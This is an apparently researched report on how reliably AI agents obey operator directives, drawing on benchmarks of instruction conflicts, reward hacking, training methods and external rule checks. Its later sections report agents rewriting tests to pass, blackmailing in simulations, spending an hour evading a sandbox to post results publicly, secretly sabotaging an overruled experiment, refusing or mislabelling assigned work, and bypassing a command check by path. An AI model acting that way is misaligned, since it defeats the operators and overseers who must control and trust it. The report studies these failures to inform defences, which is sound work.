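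Programs alone decided only about 13% of the verdicts. GPT-5.2 was involved in the rest, and a majority of three votes decided each case. In an earlier version of the test that used five votes, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 69.0% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.515).

The scores in the table depend heavily on the judge, which was GPT-5.2. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave clear verdicts. Kappa was 0.163, not far above chance. The measured pass rates of individual models changed by between −40 and +33 points, though the sample contained only a few cases per model. The absolute scores are therefore very uncertain, including GPT-5.2's assessment that Opus 4.7 follows 78.6% of rules that oppose its defaults.

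The evidence that a gap exists is stronger. Huang and colleagues separately analysed the 5,013 verdicts made by programs alone. All twelve models again scored lower on against-prior rules than they did overall, by an average of 13.1 points. This is more than twice the main result, partly because against-prior rules made up only 19% of these verdicts and so lowered the overall score less. When against-prior rules are compared with all other rules instead, the gap is about 16 points for the program-checked verdicts and 12 for the full set.

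The ranking of models is less certain. When the researchers compared models on identical occasions, no two models next to each other in the ranking differed by more than chance could explain. A model's accuracy on the same job varied by 15.6 points on average across the three rounds, so a user who tries a rules file once on one job learns little about how well the model follows it. The researchers also chose the 60 jobs partly because those jobs had separated the models in earlier runs, which may exaggerate the differences.

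### Em dashes and changing defaults

ChatGPT users have reported that it kept using em dashes after their custom instructions forbade them. OpenAI reportedly said in November 2025 that it had fixed this, but its release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 have no entry about em dashes, so they do not confirm the fix. The complaints also do not show how often ChatGPT follows such instructions, because users seldom report it when it does.

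If the reports are right, this was a failure, not an intended override. OpenAI treats choices such as how much explanation to put around code as guidelines, which users can change, and the choice of punctuation is hardly more sensitive.

The notes do show how often OpenAI changes its models' default style. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality to make the model more conversational. In March it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant, and in May it cut back on bullet points in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies.

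These changes make it hard to judge a custom instruction from everyday use. Suppose that ChatGPT uses em dashes in 80% of replies by default, and that an instruction against them prevents half of those cases, so the user sees them in 40% of replies. If OpenAI then trains the default down to 30% and the instruction still prevents half, the user sees them in 15%. The user may conclude that ChatGPT has become better at following the instruction, even though it prevents the same share of cases as before. To measure whether the instruction's effect has changed, the user would have to send the same requests with and without it, before and after the update.

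### Do models respect the intended ranking?

Developers began training models to rank instructions before most current models existed. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, examined how models prioritise system prompts, user messages and tool results. *Control Illusion* (2025), by Geng, Li and colleagues, then tested whether six models from 2024 followed a rule in the system prompt when the user asked for the opposite.

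One study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five, or answering in English or French. Each combination was tested twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt and which came from the user, for a total of 1,200 cases. A program checked whether each answer followed the system prompt's rule, the user's rule or neither.

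| Model | A single rule, no conflict | System prompt's rule, in a conflict | The same, with labels and a stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% |

The models could follow each rule when it was given alone, but when rules conflicted they usually did not prioritize the system prompt. Across several message arrangements and both short and elaborate prompts, their average compliance with the system prompt's rule ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%.

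A model that always followed the same rule in each pair, regardless of where that rule appeared, would score 50%, because each rule was in the system prompt half the time. Qwen's 10% is far below that, which suggests that it mostly followed the user's rule, as it always did in the language conflicts. GPT-4o's 47% is harder to interpret because some of its other answers followed neither rule. For instance, an answer in English with a French translation counted as following neither.

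The models' defaults also affected the results. When the researchers put both rules in the user's message with no priority, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals and at least ten sentences to fewer than five. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured those over 300. A system prompt that demanded capitals therefore conflicted with both the user's instruction and the model's default. Models rarely pointed out the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 12.0%, and in those cases it hardly ever followed the user's rule, although about half of its answers followed neither rule. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the training that Wallace and colleagues describe.

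The last column of the table shows a remedy. The researchers labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to follow if they conflicted. This raised compliance in all six models. Without the labels, a statement of priority helped much less, and it lowered GPT-4o's score from 47.0% to 36.6%. An operator could seldom use the full remedy, because the user's request would need a label before the user had written it.

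All the models in the experiment are now old. The conflicts were about form and each occurred in a single exchange, so the results do not show how a model would handle a consequential ban in the middle of a long job.

### A newer test of conflicting positions

Huang and colleagues tested conflicting instructions in a separate pilot with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and placed the two rules in each pair in different positions, such as the system prompt and a project file. They then swapped the rules and repeated the test, so that an easier rule would not favour either position. Programs scored all 916 runs, and 889 had a clear winner.

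System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for first, each with an average rank of 2.2 out of 5. Tool descriptions came next at 3.8, and skill descriptions came last at 4.6.

The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each position a strength s and estimates the chance that position A beats position B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The strengths were 0.57 for system prompts, 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user instructions, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. A rule in a system prompt would therefore prevail over one in a tool description about 75% of the time, and a project file would prevail over a skill description about 87% of the time. A system prompt would prevail over a user instruction 49% of the time.

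This last figure is very different from what OpenAI intends, but it isn't a fair test of OpenAI's ranking. It pools models from several companies, including only one from OpenAI, and an average tie could result from some models favouring the operator and others the user. Only six of the nine models individually showed the full order, with the first three tied. Four style conflicts are also a narrow basis for conclusions about email or payments.

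In the pilot, the user's message came last in the context but only tied for first, which is evidence against the idea that models simply follow whatever they read last.

A rule that loses conflicts is not necessarily one that agents ignore the rest of the time. In the main test, agents followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The researchers had placed rules where they would plausibly belong, so the kinds of rule differed and the position may not explain the gap. For the wholesale firm, the description of the email tool would be a natural place for the email directive and might work well on quiet days. But if a manager types "send the customer a quote by noon", the pilot suggests that the tool description would be likely to lose. The firm would do better to put the directive in the system prompt as well. (A manager's explicit request is one source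 of pressure on a directive. The task itself can be another, as the next section describes.)

### How Claude Code presents a rules file

The text a harness adds around a directive can also influence how much weight the directive gets. The developer blog post *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* (techtrenches.dev) claims that Claude Code tells the model that the instructions in CLAUDE.md "may or may not be relevant". The post concludes that the tool itself lowers the priority of its users' rules.

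The evidence for the wording is second-hand, since the post takes it from an article on a programming site that it does not identify further. The wording also can't be complete, because Claude Code introduces instruction files with a notice in capitals that they override default behaviour. A harness might include both this notice and a caveat that some of the material may not apply to the current task, which would be sensible for a file that covers a whole project. A model could still read the caveat as permission to skip a rule.

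Even if the wording is accurate, the conclusion that the harness leads Claude to regard the file as optional goes too far. Claude Code usually followed even outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's experiment, and McMillan's agents added the "// @tracked" comment to about two thirds of their functions. Compliance would probably have been lower if Claude had seen the file as optional, though it might be higher still without a caveat.

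The blog's example shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure. The author's file had three rules favouring strict data types in the programming language TypeScript. Claude Opus 4.6 met a mismatch between three files and forced the types to fit at one point instead of correcting them. When the author asked why, the model quoted all three rules and admitted a "direct violation of instructions". The author took this as proof that the model knew the rules and chose to break them.

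The quotation shows that the model could read the rules when it answered the question. It could probably also read them when it wrote the code, but it may have reopened the file in between. The confession, like other self-reports, is weak evidence of what caused the shortcut, which could have come from a default, from the goal of getting the code to run, or from the caveat, if there was one.

An experiment could determine how much the caveat contributes to such failures. A tester would capture the exact text that Claude Code sends to the model, check whether it contains the caveat, and run the same tasks with and without that sentence. The rest of the context, including the notice in capitals, would have to stay identical, because otherwise a change in compliance might not be due to the caveat.

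## Does a directive hold when breaking it would help finish the task?

A directive is less reliable when breaking it would help finish the task. Telling a model not to cheat usually reduces cheating but seldom eliminates it. In one experiment, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on short programming problems from 92% to 1%. On larger software projects, similarly strict wording still left the rate at 54%.

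Rules about style and format rarely conflict with finishing the task. Adding the "// @tracked" comment to a function takes an agent almost no extra work and doesn't stop it from finishing the function. But if the wholesale firm's invoice agent obeys the email directive, it may be unable to collect a debt, and then it has to report that it failed.

Training can make a model less likely to follow a directive that gets in the way of a task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on the results. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design these tasks carefully or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn high rewards, a problem called reward hacking. If the reward depends only on whether the job looks finished, breaking a rule along the way doesn't reduce it.

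Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted how often each model scored well through actions that its developers or users did not intend. The rate was 32% to 170% higher after training, in relative terms, and rose most steeply on coding tasks. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the models from before training sometimes got too little done to be able to cheat.

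### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made it impossible for a program to pass its tests by doing what the user asked. They took existing programming tasks and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 2, an altered test might pass only if it returned 3. The researchers told agents to give priority to the description, so any agent whose program passed must have broken the instructions.

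The cheating rate is therefore the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes, which a program can count without a judge. It leaves out failed attempts to cheat, so it may understate how often agents try.

The benchmark has 103 short problems, each requiring a single function, and 349 repairs to real projects with many files. In the version described here, the researchers added a second test that contradicted an existing one. The table shows how often two models cheated on the short problems under three of the wordings tested.

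| Instruction, in brief | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the description and pass all tests. Do not modify the tests. | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the description. Do not modify the tests. | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the description. If a test is flawed, stop and explain why. Do not bend the code to pass. Do not modify the tests. | 1% | 33% |

The first row is debatable evidence of cheating, because the user asked for something that only cheating could achieve. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under the second wording, which dropped the request to pass all the tests.

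A likely reason is that the looser wordings prohibited the wrong thing. On the short problems, the models had no tools, so they couldn't modify the tests anyway. They cheated by writing code to fit the tests, which the looser wordings did not explicitly forbid. The strict wording described the situation the model would face, ruled out the shortcut it was likely to take and told it what to do instead. These changes were all made at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

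The instruction's wording made much less difference on the larger projects. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with a strict instruction and 66% with a looser one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50% and 55%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Agents could edit the tests in these projects, and the Claude models did so in over 79% of the cases where they cheated. Opus 4.1 therefore broke an explicit prohibition printed in capitals on roughly two tasks in five. The rule was short, specific and easy to understand, so unclear wording is unlikely to explain these failures.

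### Giving the agent a way to stop

The strict wording told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to try again. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents the option to end a task by flagging it for a human. On the larger projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option helped much less with Opus 4.1. It reduced performance only slightly on ordinary tasks, where the tests were correct.

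Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. Giving models a permitted way out of a task greatly reduced cheating in those from OpenAI and xAI, while the other models cheated as much as before or slightly more. This option worked best in a data-entry job where one task's description was missing. When the prompt included an instruction to skip any task the agent could not solve, Grok 4 made up an answer in 7% of runs and every other model did so in fewer than 3%.

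For the wholesale firm, this suggests adding a sentence to the email directive: "If you cannot finish a job without emailing an outsider, stop and tell the accounts manager." Nobody has tested that sentence, and the results for Claude models suggest it would help some agents more than others. It would at least give the invoice agent an acceptable way to report an unpaid bill.

### Prohibiting a particular shortcut

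Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested prohibitions in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

The researchers added an instruction not to use the specific shortcut available in each setting. Cheating fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already seldom cheated. Cheating dropped nearly to zero in the sales setting but only modestly in the programming tasks with a faulty test.

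The prohibition may have worked better in the sales setting because recording an invalid sale is a distinct action, whereas code written to fit a test can look much like ordinary programming. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, there is some reason to expect the email directive to hold, because it also prohibits a distinct action. The researchers warn, however, that people who write real prompts cannot foresee every shortcut, so prohibitions will probably work less well in practice.

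All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, although the difference was clear in only three.

Most of those models date from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for two 2026 models. Both received tasks that had no legitimate solution, with and without an instruction against cheating.

| Impossible tasks | Model | Without the instruction | With it | Relative change |
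|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | −47% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | −17% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | −71% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | +32% |

The instruction reduced cheating by between a sixth and almost three quarters in the first three rows. In the last row, cheating rose by 7.6 points. That could be chance, since a rise of that size would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only with about 265 or more independent trials of each version. Either way, the Opus 4.6 results give little reason to rely on the instruction alone, though the same text worked considerably better on Mythos Preview.

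### Prohibitions against blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 tested prohibitions on much more harmful behaviour. In its simulations, models worked as company agents and faced a threat of replacement or a conflict over their goals. They could protect themselves or keep pursuing their goal by doing something harmful. In the best-known scenario, the agent could blackmail an executive, and VentureBeat reported blackmail rates as high as 96%.

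The researchers then explicitly told the models not to endanger people and not to spread personal matters unrelated to the business or "use them as leverage". The second rule describes the blackmail almost exactly. According to The Decoder, these rules reduced harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it, and models still misbehaved when instructed to let ethical principles guide all decisions. Their behaviour was mostly safe only when there was no threat and no conflict between goals.

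These scenarios were contrived. An ordinary agent is unlikely to learn that an executive plans to replace it and find compromising information about him at the same time, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often blackmail would happen in normal use. A model might also treat the scenario as fiction and play along. That explanation is less convincing because The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it believed the situation was real.

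Newer models do better on the original scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. This improvement is in the models' trained defaults, so it does not show that the added rules have become more effective.

Lynch and colleagues also built new scenarios, in which 2026 models still disobeyed instructions. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. The founder had told it to stop taking actions, but in one run it warned his investors anyway. Disobeying served an ethical purpose and did not help with the founder's task. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and ran each only 20 times per model, so their results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are in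 ordinary use.

### A model that posted its results publicly

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model was competing in a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but entrants to the challenge were supposed to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

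The model followed the challenge's instructions. It was running in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) that was supposed to block outside access. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around it, found one and posted publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

Under OpenAI's ranking, instructions that a model finds in outside material have no authority by default, so the challenge's text should not have displaced an explicit order. The model therefore seems to have put the task goal ahead of the order. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it does not say whether the order to use Slack was still in the context. The model's forgetting the order, or the order's deletion from the context, could have contributed. The hour spent getting past the sandbox is harder to explain by forgetting,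 since the barrier itself was a sign that outside access was not allowed.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used its method in their own submissions. The company paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that could pause a session.

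OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. However, OpenAI was assessing its own fix, and because it made several changes at once, the results don't show how much the improved memory for instructions contributed.

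### How rare such incidents are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring found occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The attempts were aimed at completing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5.

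This is a low rate, but most completions probably gave the model no reason to bypass anything. Long jobs also contain many completions. If each one had an independent 0.01% chance of an attempt, then a job with 1,000 completions would have a chance of

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

of containing at least one. The true figure is probably much lower, because attempts are likely to cluster in a few difficult jobs and 0.01% is an upper limit. But a firm that gives agents long and frustrating jobs should expect more attempts than the headline rate suggests.

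A model's training can determine whether a stated limit has any effect. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks whose scoring it could exploit. In a simulated security test, they told the model that it had real internet access but that every target outside the test was off limits. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

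The trained model also appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear score to pursue. If the wholesale firm tested its email directive only on jobs that could succeed without outside email, it could easily miss the same kind of problem. Its tests should include some debts that the agent cannot collect without breaking the rule.

### Does the misconduct move elsewhere?

On this evidence, a one-line prohibition usually makes models do what it forbids less often, but only occasionally brings the rate close to zero. There is less evidence on whether models then misbehave in other ways. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, cheating fell most in models such as Opus 4.1 that had cheated mainly by editing the tests. Other kinds of cheating continued, but the researchers do not show that agents switched to them.

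One experiment did track the rest of the answers. Lynch and colleagues asked models whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's instruction in each of 18 transcripts. Sonnet had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, so the right answer was always no. They added in the prompt that transcripts labelled "no" would help train future models not to behave as Sonnet had.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 77 of 90 attempts. The researchers then tightened the definition, stating that a refusal counted as non-compliance even if the reasons were ethical. With the new definition, the model gave 6 wrong labels and only 16 correct ones in 90 attempts. In the other 68 attempts it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose. With Claude Opus 4.8, the same change reduced wrong labels from 67 to 6 and produced 83 correct ones.

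The tighter rule therefore turned most of Mythos Preview's false answers into refusals and made Opus 4.8 do the job properly. A refusal is better than a false answer, and Anthropic permits it, but the operator still didn't get the labels. The models' reasons also differed from those of the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, because they objected to how the operator would use their work.

A model can also reinterpret a rule so that its preferred action seems to comply. In one run with the tighter definition, Sonnet 4.6 decided that the "genuine operator" was Anthropic, and so counted a refusal as following instructions. *Reward Hacking* likewise lists cases of models reasoning their way around explicit constraints by reading them narrowly.

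Misconduct that shifts to another form may be harder to detect. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The researchers did not test a version in which Gemini could keep objecting openly, so the restriction may not have caused the secrecy. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the runs that the situation might be a test.

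The wholesale firm could face a milder version of this problem. If its invoice agent stopped emailing debtors and messaged them through a customer portal instead, the mail log would show no violations. To find out whether the directive had achieved its purpose, the firm would have to check how the agent handled each unpaid invoice.

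## Do training or external checks make a directive hold better than prompting alone?

Both can, but they suit different directives. Training has kept small models in a broad character more reliably than a system prompt did, and checks by ordinary software have raised compliance with exact rules. Reminders and re-inserted rules still depend on the model following text in its context. Training changes the model's default behaviour, so the directive need not be in the context. An external check tests what the model does, regardless of its context.

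### Training a model to act as if it had the prompt

The idea of training a prompt into a model goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but their models had only learned to continue text. So they put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate.

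This prompt was far longer than a compact directive and demonstrated the behaviour instead of stating it. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models did better on the researchers' tests of harm avoidance.

A prompt of that length takes up space in the context, and the model has to process it every time. The researchers therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to give the same token probabilities without the prompt that the original gives with it. The training minimises

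L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy, whose weights are θ. D_KL is the measure of divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to track drift.

Suppose the original model has the wholesale firm's email directive in its context and gives a colleague's address a probability of 0.95 and a customer's 0.05. A copy without the directive gives each 0.5. The loss is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49, and training moves the copy's probabilities towards 0.95 and 0.05.

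The distilled copy therefore learns to reproduce the 5% of failures too. Distillation can protect a directive from being deleted, but its objective does not train the copy to comply better than the prompted original.

To produce the training data, Askell and colleagues ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on text with the prompt in front. Half the text was ordinary training data and half came from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They stored the model's 50 most likely tokens at each position, along with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, so the smaller models learned from the largest one's prompted behaviour.

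Training a model on a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. With the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context, a model predicts 64 next. Training on that list instead makes the model more likely to produce such lists, but doesn't make it start a new text with 64.

Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did, but human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time in direct comparisons. Askell and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

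### Training on one general principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a much shorter text could shape a model through training. They wrote nine versions of a principle that was roughly "do what's best for humanity" and picked one at random for each judgment.

A model wrote two answers to each of 97,706 questions designed to reveal traits such as a desire for power. A larger model judged which answer fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgments to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to score well.

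Human raters found this assistant about as helpful as one trained on a list of specific principles, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed less desire for power or survival. But the general principle worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. The researchers also had to include human judgments of helpfulness, because an assistant trained without them became evasive after about 250 steps.

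Specific principles still gave finer control. On questions about whether an AI insists on having its own identity, the general preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model's interpretation of a phrase like "good for humanity" comes from its training data, and that the resulting biases are hard to detect before anyone uses the model.

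These models are old, but the limitation is general. A short principle can steer a model only where the model already has a suitable idea of what the principle means. For example, no amount of training on "do what's best for humanity" would teach an agent whether the haulage subsidiary is inside the company.

### Training a character into small open models

Large developers train characters into their models but publish few details of how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a full method and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They used 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately harmful one.

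For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the statements. Preference training then made the small model more likely to answer like the larger model and less likely to give answers like its own original ones.

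In the next stage, the partly trained model wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts that asked it to reflect on itself, for example by writing a diary entry about its values. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on all 12,000 texts to fill in details of the character that the ten statements left out.

To see whether the models had changed, the researchers repeatedly asked each one to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, and a judge model identified the choice. The researchers used about 25,000 such choices to rank roughly 150 traits. The average rank correlation between the three models, where 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona.

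So the same ten statements made the three models much more alike in what they preferred. But all three learned from GLM 4.5 Air's answers, so they may have converged partly because they were imitating the same teacher. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. The 0.44 correlation is for models with no persona, and prompting all three with the loving statements might also have raised it, so the comparison doesn't show how much training adds to a prompt.

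A robustness test compared the methods by asking each model 500 questions with added instructions to drop any role, phrased in eight different ways. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from each answer. Models that had the persona only in a system prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models stayed in character best on average, and those that also went through the reflection stage did better than those with preference training alone.

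The comparison also included activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its output towards a trait. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

Most of the eight instructions asked the model to answer naturally or as itself. A trained model can do that and stay in character, because the persona is now its default, while a prompted model has to drop the persona to comply. The test is therefore good evidence that training changed the default, but weaker evidence that the persona would persist if the model were told to behave in some other specific way. A user who wants a plain answer might also see this robustness as a fault.

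In another test, the untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained one continued the conversation. The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply. The remaining rows show how often a judge model found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than the alternative's.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
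| Persona recognised, preference training only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The F1 scores are relevant to whether a directive fades, because one reply that is out of character can serve as an example for later ones. Full training made the models much better at recovering from an out-of-character reply, although the test covered only one further reply. Training's advantage in coherence over a system prompt was large in two models, but in Gemma it could be due to chance.

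Maiya and colleagues conclude that training reduced general ability only with the harmful persona. But their figures also show that Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are about four times their standard error.

Steering has broader weaknesses. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared it with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with a judge model scoring answers from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse on personas such as a pirate (67.1 against 88.7). Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Steering also transfers poorly between models. Maiya and colleagues had to set its strength by hand, at 0.7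 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

### Larger models and side effects

Two studies from 2026 trained characters into other models, and both found that the training worked but had side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, which is more than twice the size of any model that Maiya and colleagues trained. Before training, the model rarely chose the cheeses and the American companies that its rules favoured, but afterwards it almost always did. It also exploited faulty scoring less often in some tests.

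But in simulations based on the blackmail study, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. The third, whose rules came with underlying values, took them about as often as the original. A directive about cheese has no obvious connection with blackmail, so behaviour that a directive doesn't mention also needs testing after training.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained several models on twelve descriptions of a cautious character. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A larger Gemma model cooperated more but also became too cautious about bets in its favour.

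Training for other purposes can also affect how well prompts work. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes a model's performance steadier across different persona prompts, but can make the model worse at staying in character. Some of the evidence comes from comparing model families that also differ in other ways, but the result suggests one reason why a persona prompt might work less well on a new version of a model that is better at mathematics.

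None of these experiments involved training a model to obey an exact prohibition during long jobs. The evidence for training is about character and broad preferences, so the wholesale firm can infer little from it about how well a trained email directive would hold.

### Checks outside the model

A check can work whether or not the model retains the directive. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the rules in a project's AGENTS.md file into programs that check whether they are followed. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. Other models then write the check, which developers can read and edit before it takes effect.

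The method depends on the kind of rule. The table gives the number of checks that the system produced for 12 Python projects.

| Kind of rule | Example | Method | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Use pnpm, not npm (two tools for installing packages) | Intercept the command before it runs | 296 |
| Code patterns | Use a particular way of writing functions | Search the structure of the code | 241 |
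| Program structure | The user interface must not import from the database layer | Search a map of which parts depend on which | 158 |
| Design principles | Do not use another component's storage keys | Ask a model, which can only issue a warning | 93 |

Sharma had an agent running GPT-5.2 attempt 300 repairs. With the rules only in its context, 67.0% of the finished repairs contained no violations. When external checks also reported violations and the agent had up to five rounds to correct them, this rose to 88.3%, so the checks reduced the share of repairs with violations by about 65%. All the remaining violations concerned code patterns.

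The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the same checks guided the agent and scored the result. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and found that about one in six was a false alarm. An agent that rewrote acceptable code to satisfy a faulty check would have raised its score without following the rules any better. A separate judge model rated 30.1% of the repairs made with checks as free of violations, compared with 29.2% of those made without them. These ratings are also inconclusive, because the judge may have counted problems that the rules did not cover.

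A third group of agents received criticism from a language model instead of a program. Reportedly, 50.3% of their repairs passed the checks, fewer than with no feedback. This figure is doubtful because the paper reports exactly the same result, 151 clean repairs and an average of 1.01 violations, for the judge model's verdicts on that group. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree so precisely, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

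The agent fixed 57.3% of the faults with the checks and 53.0% without them, though the extra rounds may have helped. The average run took 29% longer with the checks.

### Stopping an action or reporting it

A check that blocks an action gives more protection than one that reports a violation and leaves the agent to correct it. Dhuri put a gate between coding agents and a simulated online service, and the gate used no model to decide what to block. The agents attempted 11 forbidden requests across 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them all.

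Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at the three boundaries where the gate operated, so we can't tell how much better the gate was than the rules file. With neither the gate nor the rules, the requests got through in 7 of 45 runs. A program that blocks a fixed list of requests should block all of them, so it matters more whether an agent can find another route.

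ContextCov intercepts commands by putting a substitute program where the system looks first when an agent types a command's name. An agent could bypass the substitute by giving the real program's full path. Sharma intends the method for agents that make mistakes, not for security. An agent like the one at OpenAI that spent an hour getting round its sandbox would need a stronger barrier.

### Which directives can become checks?

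A program can reliably enforce a directive if it can detect the relevant action and determine from recorded facts whether the action is allowed. The email directive meets this condition because the mail server can check each address before sending. A spending limit or a ban on a particular command also meets it.

Requirements are harder to enforce than prohibitions. A program can reject an agent's work until the tests have run, but it can't make the agent run them. Directives such as "protect the company's confidential information" and "be patient with customers" depend on meaning, so a model or a person must judge whether the agent followed them. A model can warn about a possible violation, but blocking everything it flags would stop some legitimate work.

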